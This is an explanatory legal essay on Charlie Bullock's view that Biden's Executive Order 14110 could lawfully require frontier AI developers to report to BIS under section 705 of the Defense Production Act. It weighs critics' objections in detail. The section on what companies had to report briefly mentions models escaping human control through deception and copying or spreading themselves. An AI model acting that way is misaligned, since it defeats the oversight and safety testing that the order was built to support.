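# Charlie Bullock on the legal basis of Biden's AI Executive Order 14110

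## Biden's order and what Bullock wrote about it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies building the most powerful AI models to report to the federal government. Biden cited the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed during the Korean War, as the legal basis for this requirement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, examined that legal basis in 2024. He thought this use of the Act was unusual and accepted that people could reasonably object to it as policy, but he found the main arguments against its legality weak.

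### Why an order needs a statute behind it

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch, and Congress does not vote on it. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an essay about a later order by President Trump, Bullock (2025) describes the legal effect of executive orders narrowly, saying that the President can use them to announce the executive branch's policy goals and to direct officials and agencies.

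An order to the Secretary of Commerce binds the Secretary, but it puts no duty on a software company until the Secretary, or an agency under the Secretary, imposes a requirement on that company. The agency needs authority from Congress to do that, and it can typically issue regulations only where a statute authorizes regulations of that kind. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, applied this rule to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of Biden's reporting requirement. Whether Biden could demand reports from AI developers therefore depends mostly on how broadly an old statute can be read.

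Most of the order needed no such help, because Biden addressed it to his own government. The Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages and opens with eight principles, which cover subjects such as the safety of AI systems, workers' interests, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. It then gives agencies tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for AI developers on testing their systems for flaws. The Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools for checking whether a model could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on best practices for financial institutions. None of these tasks required AI companies to do anything.

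In Section 4.2, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large, general AI models that could perform well at tasks posing serious risks to security or public safety. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. Biden cited the Defense Production Act as the authority for both requirements. The same section also called for rules on American cloud-computing providers with foreign customers, citing the International Emergency Economic Powers Act instead. But the reporting duty was what bound AI developers directly, and the argument over the order's legality was largely about that duty.

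### The Defense Production Act

In their Congressional Research Service history, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, Neenan and Nicastro (2023) trace the Defense Production Act (DPA) to the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. Those laws let the executive branch regulate industry during the Second World War, and most of the powers lapsed after 1945. When war broke out in Korea in June 1950, President Truman asked Congress for new ones, and the DPA became law on 8 September. Even before the DPA, the Second War Powers Act let the President make companies hand over the records and reports needed to enforce that earlier law.

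The original DPA had seven titles and let the President requisition property, ration consumer goods, cap wages and prices, force the settlement of some labor disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953, and only Titles I, III and VII remain in force.

Under Title I the President can make a company accept government contracts and put them ahead of its other customers. According to Neenan and Nicastro, the Defense Department reports that it puts a priority rating in virtually every eligible contract. Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities across the economy, though no President has done so since the end of the Cold War. Title III allows loans, loan guarantees and purchases to build up production that the country needs for its defense. Title VII holds the general provisions, including the Act's definitions and an antitrust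 shield for industry agreements that the President approves. It also contains the provision that matters for Biden's order, section 705, which grants the power to obtain information from companies.

Nearly everything in the Act hangs on the phrase "national defense". A President who uses any of the major powers has to connect that use to it, and Congress has stretched the phrase a long way. In 1950 it meant the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency substantially concerned with defense. Neenan and Nicastro set that beside the present definition, which takes in

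- military and energy production or construction,
- military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations,
- homeland security, stockpiling and space,
- emergency preparedness, and
- the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure,

plus activities directly related to the programs on the list. Congress last amended it in 2009, when it added homeland security and the infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. AI does not appear by name. Critical infrastructure does, and in section 4.2 Biden invoked both "the national defense" and "the protection of critical infrastructure".

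Presidents of both parties have made use of this breadth. The government used Title I in 2001 to secure natural gas for utilities facing blackouts, and in 2017 for disaster relief in Puerto Rico. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, Biden later used it for clean energy technology, and Trump used it for natural gas in April 2026. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes the statute's breadth, calling it "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". This criticism has some force as a complaint about policy but less as a legal argument, since Congress itself widened the definition.

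Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. By 2023 Congress had renewed it 53 times, often for short periods, and Biden's order fell within a six-year renewal that ran to 30 September 2025. Extensions since then have been brief. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records one in November 2025 that extended the Act to 30 January 2026. The next ran to 30 September 2026. A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding package, moves the date to 11 December 2026, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap became law in early September. A few provisions never expire, but Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) is not one of them, so a President who wanted to demand such reports again would need Congress to keep the Act in force.

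A pending bill would renew the Act for longer, extending it to 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41-0 in April 2026. It would also narrow the circumstances in which a President can use the Title I priorities power and again widen the definition of national defense, this time with an emphasis on public health.

### Bullock's two pieces on the order

Bullock is Senior Policy Director of LawAI's U.S. Law and Policy team. According to LawAI's profile, *Charlie Bullock*, he advises state and federal policymakers and publishes legal research that is practically relevant to American AI policy. His recent subjects include federal preemption of state AI laws (when federal law overrides state law), whistleblower protection, and how the end of Chevron deference will affect AI regulation. Under that old rule, courts were supposed to defer to an agency's reasonable reading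 of an unclear statute. Bullock has a law degree from Yale.

Bullock first dealt with Biden's order at length in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo he wrote with four co-authors, which LawAI published in July 2024. The order was only one of its subjects. The memo started from a proposal then current among people who worry about frontier models, the most advanced AI systems of the day. The proposal would have the government track and license the hardware for making such models, track and license their creation, and license their release. Bullock and his co-authors called this package "AI Oversight" and asked how much of it the executive branch could put in place under existing laws.

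Their short answer was "no", since a complete regime would almost certainly require new legislation. They added that in the vast majority of cases a President should not create a licensing program for a transformative technology without Congress anyway. The rest of the memo surveys existing laws in eleven sections, from the most useful to the most far-fetched. They put the DPA first, and also considered export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) promising. The Atomic Energy Act, copyright law and the rules on dangerous pathogens come further down.

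They deliberately made the list broad, and a law's inclusion does not establish that using it would be legal. They included some laws whose use would "likely face serious legal challenges", and declined to estimate the odds of any lawsuit because too much would depend on how the government used the law.

The DPA section shows why the Act ranked so high. Biden's order already used section 705 to track the creation of AI models, and the memo rates some further use of the Act for oversight as "reasonably likely". Other parts of the Act could, in theory, do more. Under section 708, the President could protect AI companies from antitrust suits by approving agreements among them to share safety information, or even to pause or pace the growth of their training runs. Title III subsidies could come with conditions. The most drastic idea is to use Title I to allocate scarce chips only to companies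 that met licensing requirements, or to order companies that failed them to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous models.

Bullock and his co-authors did not expect the Title I idea to happen. They called it "unprecedentedly aggressive" and noted that during the pandemic officials used Title I to get masks and ventilators made, never to restrict production. A reporting requirement is a modest use of the Act compared with a licensing system based on the power to allocate chips. Even so, the memo describes Biden's use of section 705 as historically unusual and as raising "potentially troubling issues relating to executive overreach", but it dismisses the public arguments against its legality as "legally dubious".

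Bullock wrote about the subject again, this time alone, in an October 2024 post, a little over a month after BIS published a proposed rule to regularize the reporting requirement. He described the rule as dry and procedural, but also as possibly the most significant AI regulation the United States had yet proposed, because it would give the government steady information about the most advanced models. He was slightly firmer on legality than the memo, writing that the criticisms came from legitimate concerns about the separation of powers but "were not legally sound". He would still have preferred a law from Congress that explicitly authorized such a system.

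### The December 2025 essay

*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (December 2025) is about President Trump's order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", although its title could be mistaken for a reference to Biden's. Trump signed his order on 11 December 2025, almost eleven months after he revoked Biden's. The essay updates Bullock's *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), a commentary on a leaked draft of the Trump order. Neither piece analyzes Executive Order 14110.

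Biden's order was meant to get information from AI companies, while Trump's is meant to get rid of state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. Bullock examines four legal issues with Trump's order. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a litigation task force to sue states, partly on the theory that their AI laws burden interstate commerce. Bullock thinks that theory would probably fail against the laws that opponents cite most often. Trump also told agencies to withhold federal grants from states with disfavored AI laws, including part of a $42.45 billion broadband program. Bullock is unsure about this, because Congress did not authorize the Commerce Department to hold back broadband money for unrelated reasons but did make the department's decisions in that program very hard to challenge in court. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is to consider a federal disclosure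 standard for AI models that would override state transparency laws, but its governing statute covers telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is to argue that the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices preempts certain state laws, presumably including Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thinks Colorado's law is a bad one, but that states would probably win that case.

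Biden's reporting duty comes up once, in the discussion of the FCC. Bullock could not tell from Trump's order what legal authority the disclosure standard would rest on, so he compared it with the earlier duty. BIS, he wrote, "controversially attempted to impose reporting requirements" on frontier developers under section 705. But BIS is the agency that has historically used section 705, and he knew of no comparable authority for the FCC. Bullock added the word "controversially" to a sentence that appears without it in the November commentary. He was noting that the duty was disputed, and he does not go on to agree with the critics. If anything, the comparison favors Biden's order, since BIS could at least point to a statute about collecting information from industry.

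## How the Defense Production Act was used to require reports from AI developers

BIS could cite section 705(a) of the DPA, which lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The President may use these powers as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the DPA. Congress added that they include gathering information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense.

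Congress also required the President to issue regulations limiting the power. Officials may use it only after a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of an inquiry, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Neither condition seems to be much of an obstacle for AI. The leading developers were already voluntarily sharing some safety information with the government, but Bullock points out in his October 2024 post that voluntary commitments let companies decide what to share and when.

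The opening words of section 705 extend the President's power to demand information for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. A President might therefore try to keep using the power after a lapse, although section 705 is itself among the provisions that expire.

### From the President to BIS

Section 705 gives its power to the President, but President Obama delegated most of the DPA's powers to the heads of departments in *Executive Order 13603* (2012). Section 104(d)(2) of that order requires the Secretary of Commerce to analyze whether industry can support the national defense. Section 802 gives department heads the Title VII powers they need for such tasks and allows them to delegate those powers to their subordinates. The Commerce Department delegated its share to BIS.

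Obama's 2012 order expressly included the power to issue subpoenas for several other functions, but not for these industry analyses. This made little difference for AI, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a mandatory survey and then proposed a regulation. BIS tells companies that receive its surveys that they must answer, citing section 705 of the Act and its own survey regulations (15 CFR Part 702). The 2012 order is still in force, as amended by President Trump on 13 March 2026. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a commentary on the amendment by the law firm Covington, calls the order the government's "operating manual" for the Act.

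In section 4.2 of his order, Biden cited the DPA as a whole and never mentioned section 705, so Bullock and his co-authors had to infer which provision he meant when they wrote LawAI's 2024 memo. Section 705 covers "information", "reports" and "records", and Biden told Commerce to collect "information, reports, or records". Gina Raimondo, then the Secretary of Commerce, had also said on 26 January 2024 that her department was using the Act "to do a survey" of companies training large language models, and Commerce's surveys of this kind usually rest on section 705. They concluded that section 705 "appears to be" the main provision involved. BIS confirmed this that September, when it quoted section 705(a) at length in its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024).

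### What companies had to report

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, dual-use foundation models. These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and generally without human labeling. They also had to perform very well at dangerous tasks, or be easy to modify so that they did. Biden's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

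According to the order's text in the Federal Register, developers had to report on

- their current and planned work on training such models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers,
- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it) and how the company protected them, and
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, along with the company's safety measures.

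Biden wanted the red-team tests to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run involving biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, or a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

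### The January 2024 survey

Biden gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024. BIS met the deadline on 26 January by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, these models. Raimondo spoke about the survey the same day at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford. According to the law firm Akin Gump's note on her remarks, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the companies would also have to provide information on their safety testing.

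On 29 January, Commerce's social media accounts announced that companies now had to report, especially on safety tests. Six months later, LawAI's memo found that the department had published no rule or notice about the requirement and no further details. The proposed rule made the requirement clearer. Mondaq's article on the rule, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, concluded that the January announcements had apparently referred to this survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it a "pilot survey" in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

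### The proposed rule

BIS published the rule on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October, the 30-day minimum required by section 709 of the DPA. That minimum applies even though DPA regulations are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal rulemaking. The rule would have turned the one-off survey into an ongoing reporting requirement. Companies that had already answered the survey in full would only have had to report later changes.

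Biden had set interim thresholds and left Commerce to revise them. BIS kept the main figures but changed some of the details.

| | Biden's order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
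| Cluster's networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster's location | A single datacenter | No such condition |

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Tripling the networking speed in the cluster test would have exempted owners of clusters with slower connections, while dropping the single-datacenter condition could have extended the test to machines spread over several buildings. The training test was less selective than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Any AI training run above 10^26 operations would have required a notice, whether or not the model looked dangerous, and "training" included later fine-tuning as well as the initial run.

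The duty would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and to anyone located in the United States. BIS said that a "company" could be a university or a nonprofit research center. Each quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a developer or cluster owner would have had to email BIS about any activity above the thresholds, including anything planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer them. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete notice or answer, and 7 days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could have asked for more time to clarify.

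Suppose a company planned to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, in August. It would not have to include the run in its 15 January notice, which would cover plans up to 15 July, but it would have to include it in its 15 April notice, which would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would therefore learn of the run at least three and a half months before it began. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would be due by 31 May, at least two months before the run began.

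After its last notice of any such activity, a company would also have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. If the October notice was the last to mention the August run, these confirmations would have continued until July two years later.

Anyone with a reportable cluster had the means to carry out a reportable training run within weeks, and BIS would have known who they were. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the training threshold. The August run would take about 23 days. Real training is slower, and at 40 percent of the maximum speed the two runs would take about 29 and 58 days. The quarterly schedule had a weakness, because a company that decided in late July to start a run in August could finish it before its next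 notice was due in October. Few companies would plan such an expensive run so late, but the rule did not require earlier notice.

BIS had wide freedom over the questions. They had to cover the subjects in Biden's order but "may not be limited to" them. BIS also added a subject of its own: other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. It is broad enough to cover almost anything BIS might want to know about a frontier model. In the preamble, BIS attributed this subject to section 4.2(a)(i) of Biden's order, but it does not appear there.

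The reporting requirements would have applied to few companies at first. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year.

### Penalties and confidentiality

A company that ignored BIS would have been breaking the law. Under section 705(c), anyone who willfully fails to comply with the section or its regulations faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term would be a serious matter for its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance under section 706. Section 707 protects anyone who complies with a regulation made under the DPA from liability for doing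 so, even if a court later strikes that regulation down.

Much of the information BIS wanted was commercially valuable, and some of it would have been useful to thieves. Section 705(d) bars the government from publishing or disclosing information that the President deems confidential, or for which the company has requested confidential treatment, unless the President finds that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to report. BIS said it would treat everything it received under the AI rule as confidential, without waiting for a request. That would have kept the reports from competitors and the public, but the government could still have used them to make policy.

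### BIS's defense rationale

Because section 705 serves the purposes of the DPA, BIS had to explain how safety tests of commercial AI models relate to the national defense. This explanation takes up a large part of the rule's preamble in the Federal Register.

BIS first said that manufacturers of weapons and equipment were already using AI to make aircraft and missile launchers more maneuverable and accurate, to clean up the signals that satellites and radar pick up, and to speed up the response to cyberattacks. Dual-use foundation models might improve all of these further. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building such models, or had the hardware to do so, to judge whether to stimulate their development.

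BIS also argued that the government needed to see how developers had trained and tested their models to judge whether they were safe. A model that behaves unpredictably could cause accidents, and the military cannot use it where mistakes could kill people. The government also needed to know about developers' cybersecurity, since an enemy might disable or manipulate a model on which the armed forces depended. Finally, BIS argued that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models, for example to develop weapons, and that the government had to know about dangerous capabilities to prepare the defense industry for them.

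The argument about equipment fits the traditional purpose of industrial surveys. The argument about misuse is less closely related to production, but BIS connected the two by suggesting that the government might need to invest in the defense industry to counter the danger. BIS also could have used more of the statute. It built its case almost entirely on the defense industry, and when it quoted the DPA's definition of national defense, it left out the sentence on critical infrastructure, which Biden had invoked.

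### How this differed from earlier surveys

BIS has long conducted industrial base assessments. *Industrial Base Assessments*, an archived list of its past studies, includes reports on aircraft ejection seats and semiconductor materials from 1997 and on optoelectronics from 1998. BIS described its usual method in *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office. Another agency, often part of the Defense Department, requests a study. BIS tests a draft questionnaire on experts and companies, then surveys the industry on topics such as employment, finances, suppliers and research. It usually asks for three years of past data and one year of forecasts, and delivers a report within 12 to 18 months of the request. The filing lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among BIS's recent surveys, presumably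 the one from January 2024.

The Commerce Department had studied AI before, releasing the results in August 1994 (Charles, 1995, *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector*). Its Office of Industrial Resource Administration sent questionnaires to companies and universities. In the resulting report, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, the office put the world market for AI at about $900 million in 1993, with the United States accounting for over 60 percent. Of the 34 companies and 22 universities that gave an opinion on America's standing in the field, half of the companies and 59 percent of the universities thought that the American lead was eroding and that the country was already behind in some areas. The office blamed slow commercialization and cuts in military research funding.

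The 1994 study is a useful precedent for treating AI as a defense-relevant industry. It is a limited precedent for Biden's reporting duty because Congress had asked for the study, through two defense authorization acts that required reports on critical technologies, and because the study ended when the office published its findings.

Under the 2024 rule, reporting would have continued indefinitely. Bullock regards this as the main departure from past practice, and the 2024 memo had already called it unusual. It had some precedent in the DPA system, since Obama's 2012 order told agencies to assess the country's industrial base "on an ongoing basis", but BIS had usually done so through separate studies. The rule was also more open-ended, because BIS could change its questions as AI and the methods for testing it developed. It would also have taken each company far more time, about 333 hours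 a year (5,000 hours shared among 15 companies), compared with about 11 hours for a typical BIS survey.

Bullock adds that BIS wanted the information to make policy, not just to write a report. The contrast is a little less sharp, because the earlier assessments were also supposed to help policymakers. But each was a single document that began to go out of date on publication, while BIS wanted "the most accurate, up-to-date information" at the time of each decision. The last finding of the 1994 study was already that the statistics kept on AI were inadequate for developing informed policy options.

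## The objections to the order's legality and Bullock's answers

Most of the legal criticism of Biden's reporting requirement came before BIS published its proposed rule, so critics were responding to the order itself, which cited the DPA without elaborating. In February 2024, Utah's attorney general, Sean Reyes, led 20 states in a letter to Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General's summary, the states argued that the DPA lets a President order the production of materials for military defense, but not supervise the development of a new technology. At a House subcommittee hearing the next month, three of the four expert witnesses called the order an overreach, according to the transcript (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024).

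The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, sued in January 2024 for government records about the order, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024). The suit did not challenge the order's legality, and no court has ruled on that. The most complete legal argument against the order came a year later from Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University.

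Bullock and his co-authors answered the early objections mainly in a long footnote (24) in LawAI's July 2024 memo. Bullock wrote about them again on his own that October.

### Whether the DPA requires an emergency

Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the House hearing, said that the DPA gives the President extraordinary powers for wars and national emergencies. She argued that the country was not at war and that AI, if it was an emergency, was not a temporary one, so the powers Biden was claiming had "no logical sunset". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) made a similar argument against BIS's proposed rule. In *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, two of its staff, Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024), accused Biden of fabricating "a never-ending crisis".

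Footnote 24 of LawAI's memo has a short answer, which is that section 705 does not require a national emergency.

This is right, and other parts of the DPA support it. James Baker, a former federal judge, describes several of them in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), a paper on using the Act for AI. Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that there is no other way to meet defense needs. Title III requires seven determinations. Congress evidently knew how to put conditions on a DPA power, and it did not make an emergency a condition of section 705. Even Mehra quotes the DPA's statement that it serves defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

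One can still think Congress should reserve the DPA for emergencies. Schmidt and Kimbrell want to change the law so that presidential determinations under the DPA lapse after 30 days unless Congress approves them.

### Whether the DPA is only about production

The attorneys general wrote, as quoted by Schmidt and Kimbrell, that the DPA allows the government "to promote and prioritize production, not to gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, made a fuller version of this argument at the House hearing. He said the DPA was meant to protect American industry's ability to supply what defense and disaster recovery need. He argued that there was no shortage to fix because the United States already led the world in AI, and that reports to the government would not have increased the supply anyway. When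 a congressman asked what goods the order told companies to produce, Chilson replied, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information".

Bullock and his co-authors found this unconvincing. They wrote in LawAI's memo that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding or computer-controlled machining. As a precedent, they cited BIS's use of section 705 in 2018 to study the supply chain of the Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft. More than ten pages of the BIS report cover what the manufacturers were paying for physical security and cybersecurity. In his October post, Bullock added that Presidents of both parties had used the DPA for decades for purposes not directly related to defense production, such as stopping Chinese companies from buying stakes in American semiconductor firms.

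The semiconductor example weakens the attorneys general's argument the most, because blocking a purchase plainly restricts business. But Congress granted that power in a separate section of the DPA, so the example is weak evidence of how far section 705 reaches.

The C-17 study is about section 705 itself, but it is a precedent for only part of what BIS wanted from AI developers. Asking how a company protects its model weights is much like asking how an aircraft supplier protects its factory. But BIS also wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. That question is about how the finished product could be misused, and the study's coverage of security spending is a weak precedent for it.

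The objection also depends on the claim that the order restricted production. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told the hearing that developers would have to "submit to government-run red teaming", and that the order signaled that they should seek permission before innovating. But companies had to report the results of red-team tests, and section 4.2 did not make them wait for approval before training or releasing a model. Chilson's worry was more realistic. He thought some companies would keep their models below the reporting threshold to avoid the paperwork. Some might have, but almost any reporting rule with a threshold has this effect, including ones that Congress has clearly authorized.

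### Whether AI safety falls within "national defense"

In November 2023 the law firm Morrison Foerster set out the DPA's definition of national defense in a client note, *The AI Executive Order*, and left open whether the required disclosures fell within it. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that they did not. She bases her reading on the ordinary meaning of the definition's words and on the DPA's history, and concludes that the definition covers tangible needs directly connected to the nation's security, such as vaccines in a pandemic or minerals for weapons. In her view, both Trump and Biden exceeded their authority under the DPA, Trump by using it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and Biden by using it to speed up the production of baby formula.

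Mehra points out that AI was not in short supply and that the AI market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. She adds that Biden justified the order with concerns about ethics, bias and jobs, which have little to do with defense.

Bullock and his co-authors rely on the breadth of the statutory definition. In LawAI's memo, they add that the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, had put "next-generation AI" and "safe and/or secure AI" on its February 2022 list of critical and emerging technologies, which are those that might matter to national security. The Defense Department was also treating AI as critical. They find it hard to imagine a court deciding that the security flaws of a new and potentially dangerous technology were irrelevant to a law meant to promote "the security of the United States".

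Bullock's argument is stronger than Mehra's. The passages Mehra quotes about ethics, bias and jobs come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2, which created the reporting requirement, was about models that could threaten security or public safety.

The technology list is weaker evidence than the definition, since the executive branch wrote it and a President cannot expand a statute by putting something on a list. But the list predates the order by 20 months, so nobody wrote it to justify the reporting requirement. Schmidt and Kimbrell, the critics at the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, also make a partial concession. They complain that the "broad definition in the statute leaves it vulnerable to abuse" and ask Congress to narrow the definition, which would be less urgent if it already ruled out orders like Biden's.

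### Whether BIS could collect information continuously in peacetime

Bullock concedes more on this objection than on any other. The 2024 memo supports the concern about executive overreach by citing President George H. W. Bush, who objected to a milder use of section 705.

On 28 October 1992 Bush signed a bill renewing the DPA. In his signing statement, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, he wrote that using section 705 to collect data on the country's industrial base would "intrude inappropriately in peacetime" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. He thought this was unnecessary for defense and inconsistent with their liberties. He told agencies to ask companies to provide the data voluntarily, and not to use subpoenas, search warrants or other intrusive methods without the President's specific approval.

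Bullock says that Bush's remark is not legally binding. It is an even weaker legal objection than Bullock suggests, because the instruction covered only data collection under section 722 of the DPA. Bush (1992) added that agencies could still use section 705 to support other DPA programs. He also reserved the option of approving intrusive methods for section 722, which would have been pointless if he had thought they were illegal. Bullock omits both qualifications, although they would have supported his argument.

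Baker offers the critics more support, but only in part. He wrote in 2021 that "Section 705 is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong," and he thought the government could use it to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs. He also expected "challenge and controversy" if officials did so, especially once they went beyond traditional defense contractors to commercial AI and social media companies. Baker wanted the government to test the limits of the law early, and he advised people who thought the DPA reached too far to seek an amendment instead of suing. He was surprised at how rarely anyone had litigated the DPA. Outside the review of foreign investments, most of the leading cases date from the 1950s, so neither side has much recent case law to cite.

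In his October post, Bullock quotes Baker on both points and answers that nothing in the DPA indicates that surveys under section 705 cannot be continuous. He could have added that section 705 allows the President to obtain information "by regulation" and to require companies to keep records. Regulations usually set standing rules, and keeping records takes time, so these words fit an ongoing duty at least as well as a one-off survey. The title page of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) shows that BIS also proposed to write the duty into its existing survey regulations.

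Some critics overstated how new the order's use of the DPA was. BIS had been running mandatory surveys under section 705 for decades, but at the hearing Chilson and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, both said they knew of no earlier case in which the government had used the DPA to extract information from companies. Chilson later said, more carefully, that nobody had used the DPA before for a regulatory purpose like making AI safer.

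The transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability also records worries about free speech and data security. Thierer feared that officials would use what they learned to pressure companies, and Chilson feared that people would avoid using AI tools to say things the government might dislike. Mace doubted that Commerce could keep the data safe, since hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. These fears are all about what might happen to the information after it was reported, and none of the witnesses argued that the First Amendment barred the government from requiring the reports.

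### Whether the reports would have served the DPA itself

Mehra's best argument concerns a phrase in Section 705 that Bullock passes over quickly. The section lets the President collect information needed for the "enforcement or administration" of the DPA. She reads this as tying the power to the DPA's main purpose, ensuring that goods and services critical to national defense are available. She thinks the reports Biden required were better suited to designing future AI regulation.

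Footnote 24 says that the phrase might "at most" require the information to be relevant to national defense. That seems too generous to the government. Whether a chatbot can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen matters to homeland security, but it is less obvious how knowing this would help an official administer the DPA, for instance by deciding which contracts to prioritize or which factories should get loans.

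Mehra takes her legal test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a case about an order President Clinton issued under a government procurement law. That law let the President act as he deemed necessary to carry out its provisions, which is about as broad as section 705. The federal appeals court in Washington still required a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the law's purposes. Mehra would also require a DPA order on AI to address specific, identifiable threats and tangible defense needs, but she bases these conditions more on how Presidents have used the DPA than on its text.

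BIS could have shown a nexus for much of the information it wanted. Section 705 expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Such a study could properly include the number of companies training frontier models, the computing power they own, and how well they protect models that the armed forces might depend on. BIS also wanted to know whether the government should stimulate the development of these models, and Title III of the DPA funds that kind of support.

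Requiring companies to report the results of tests for misuse is harder to justify under the Defense Production Act. BIS linked these results to investment in the defense industry, which is a plausible but indirect connection. The power to ask about anything else that raised national security concerns would have been the part of the rule most vulnerable to legal challenge. A court could well have accepted the reporting requirement as a whole and still objected to particular questions.

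Mehra's proposals narrow the disagreement. She thinks courts would probably accept an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, as long as the President issued it to guard against foreign adversaries. BIS would have collected some of the same information, and it cited foreign adversaries as one reason for doing so.

### Major questions and the end of Chevron deference

Nine days after Biden signed the order, the commentary *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, warned that courts had become less willing to let agencies use old statutes in new and bold ways. It cited the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance.

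Mehra argues that the doctrine might apply to Biden's order. Companies would need staff and systems to prepare their reports, and might delay product releases. AI regulation was also clearly under active political debate, since state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 80. She admits she has no dollar figures for the cost, and that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, not executive orders.

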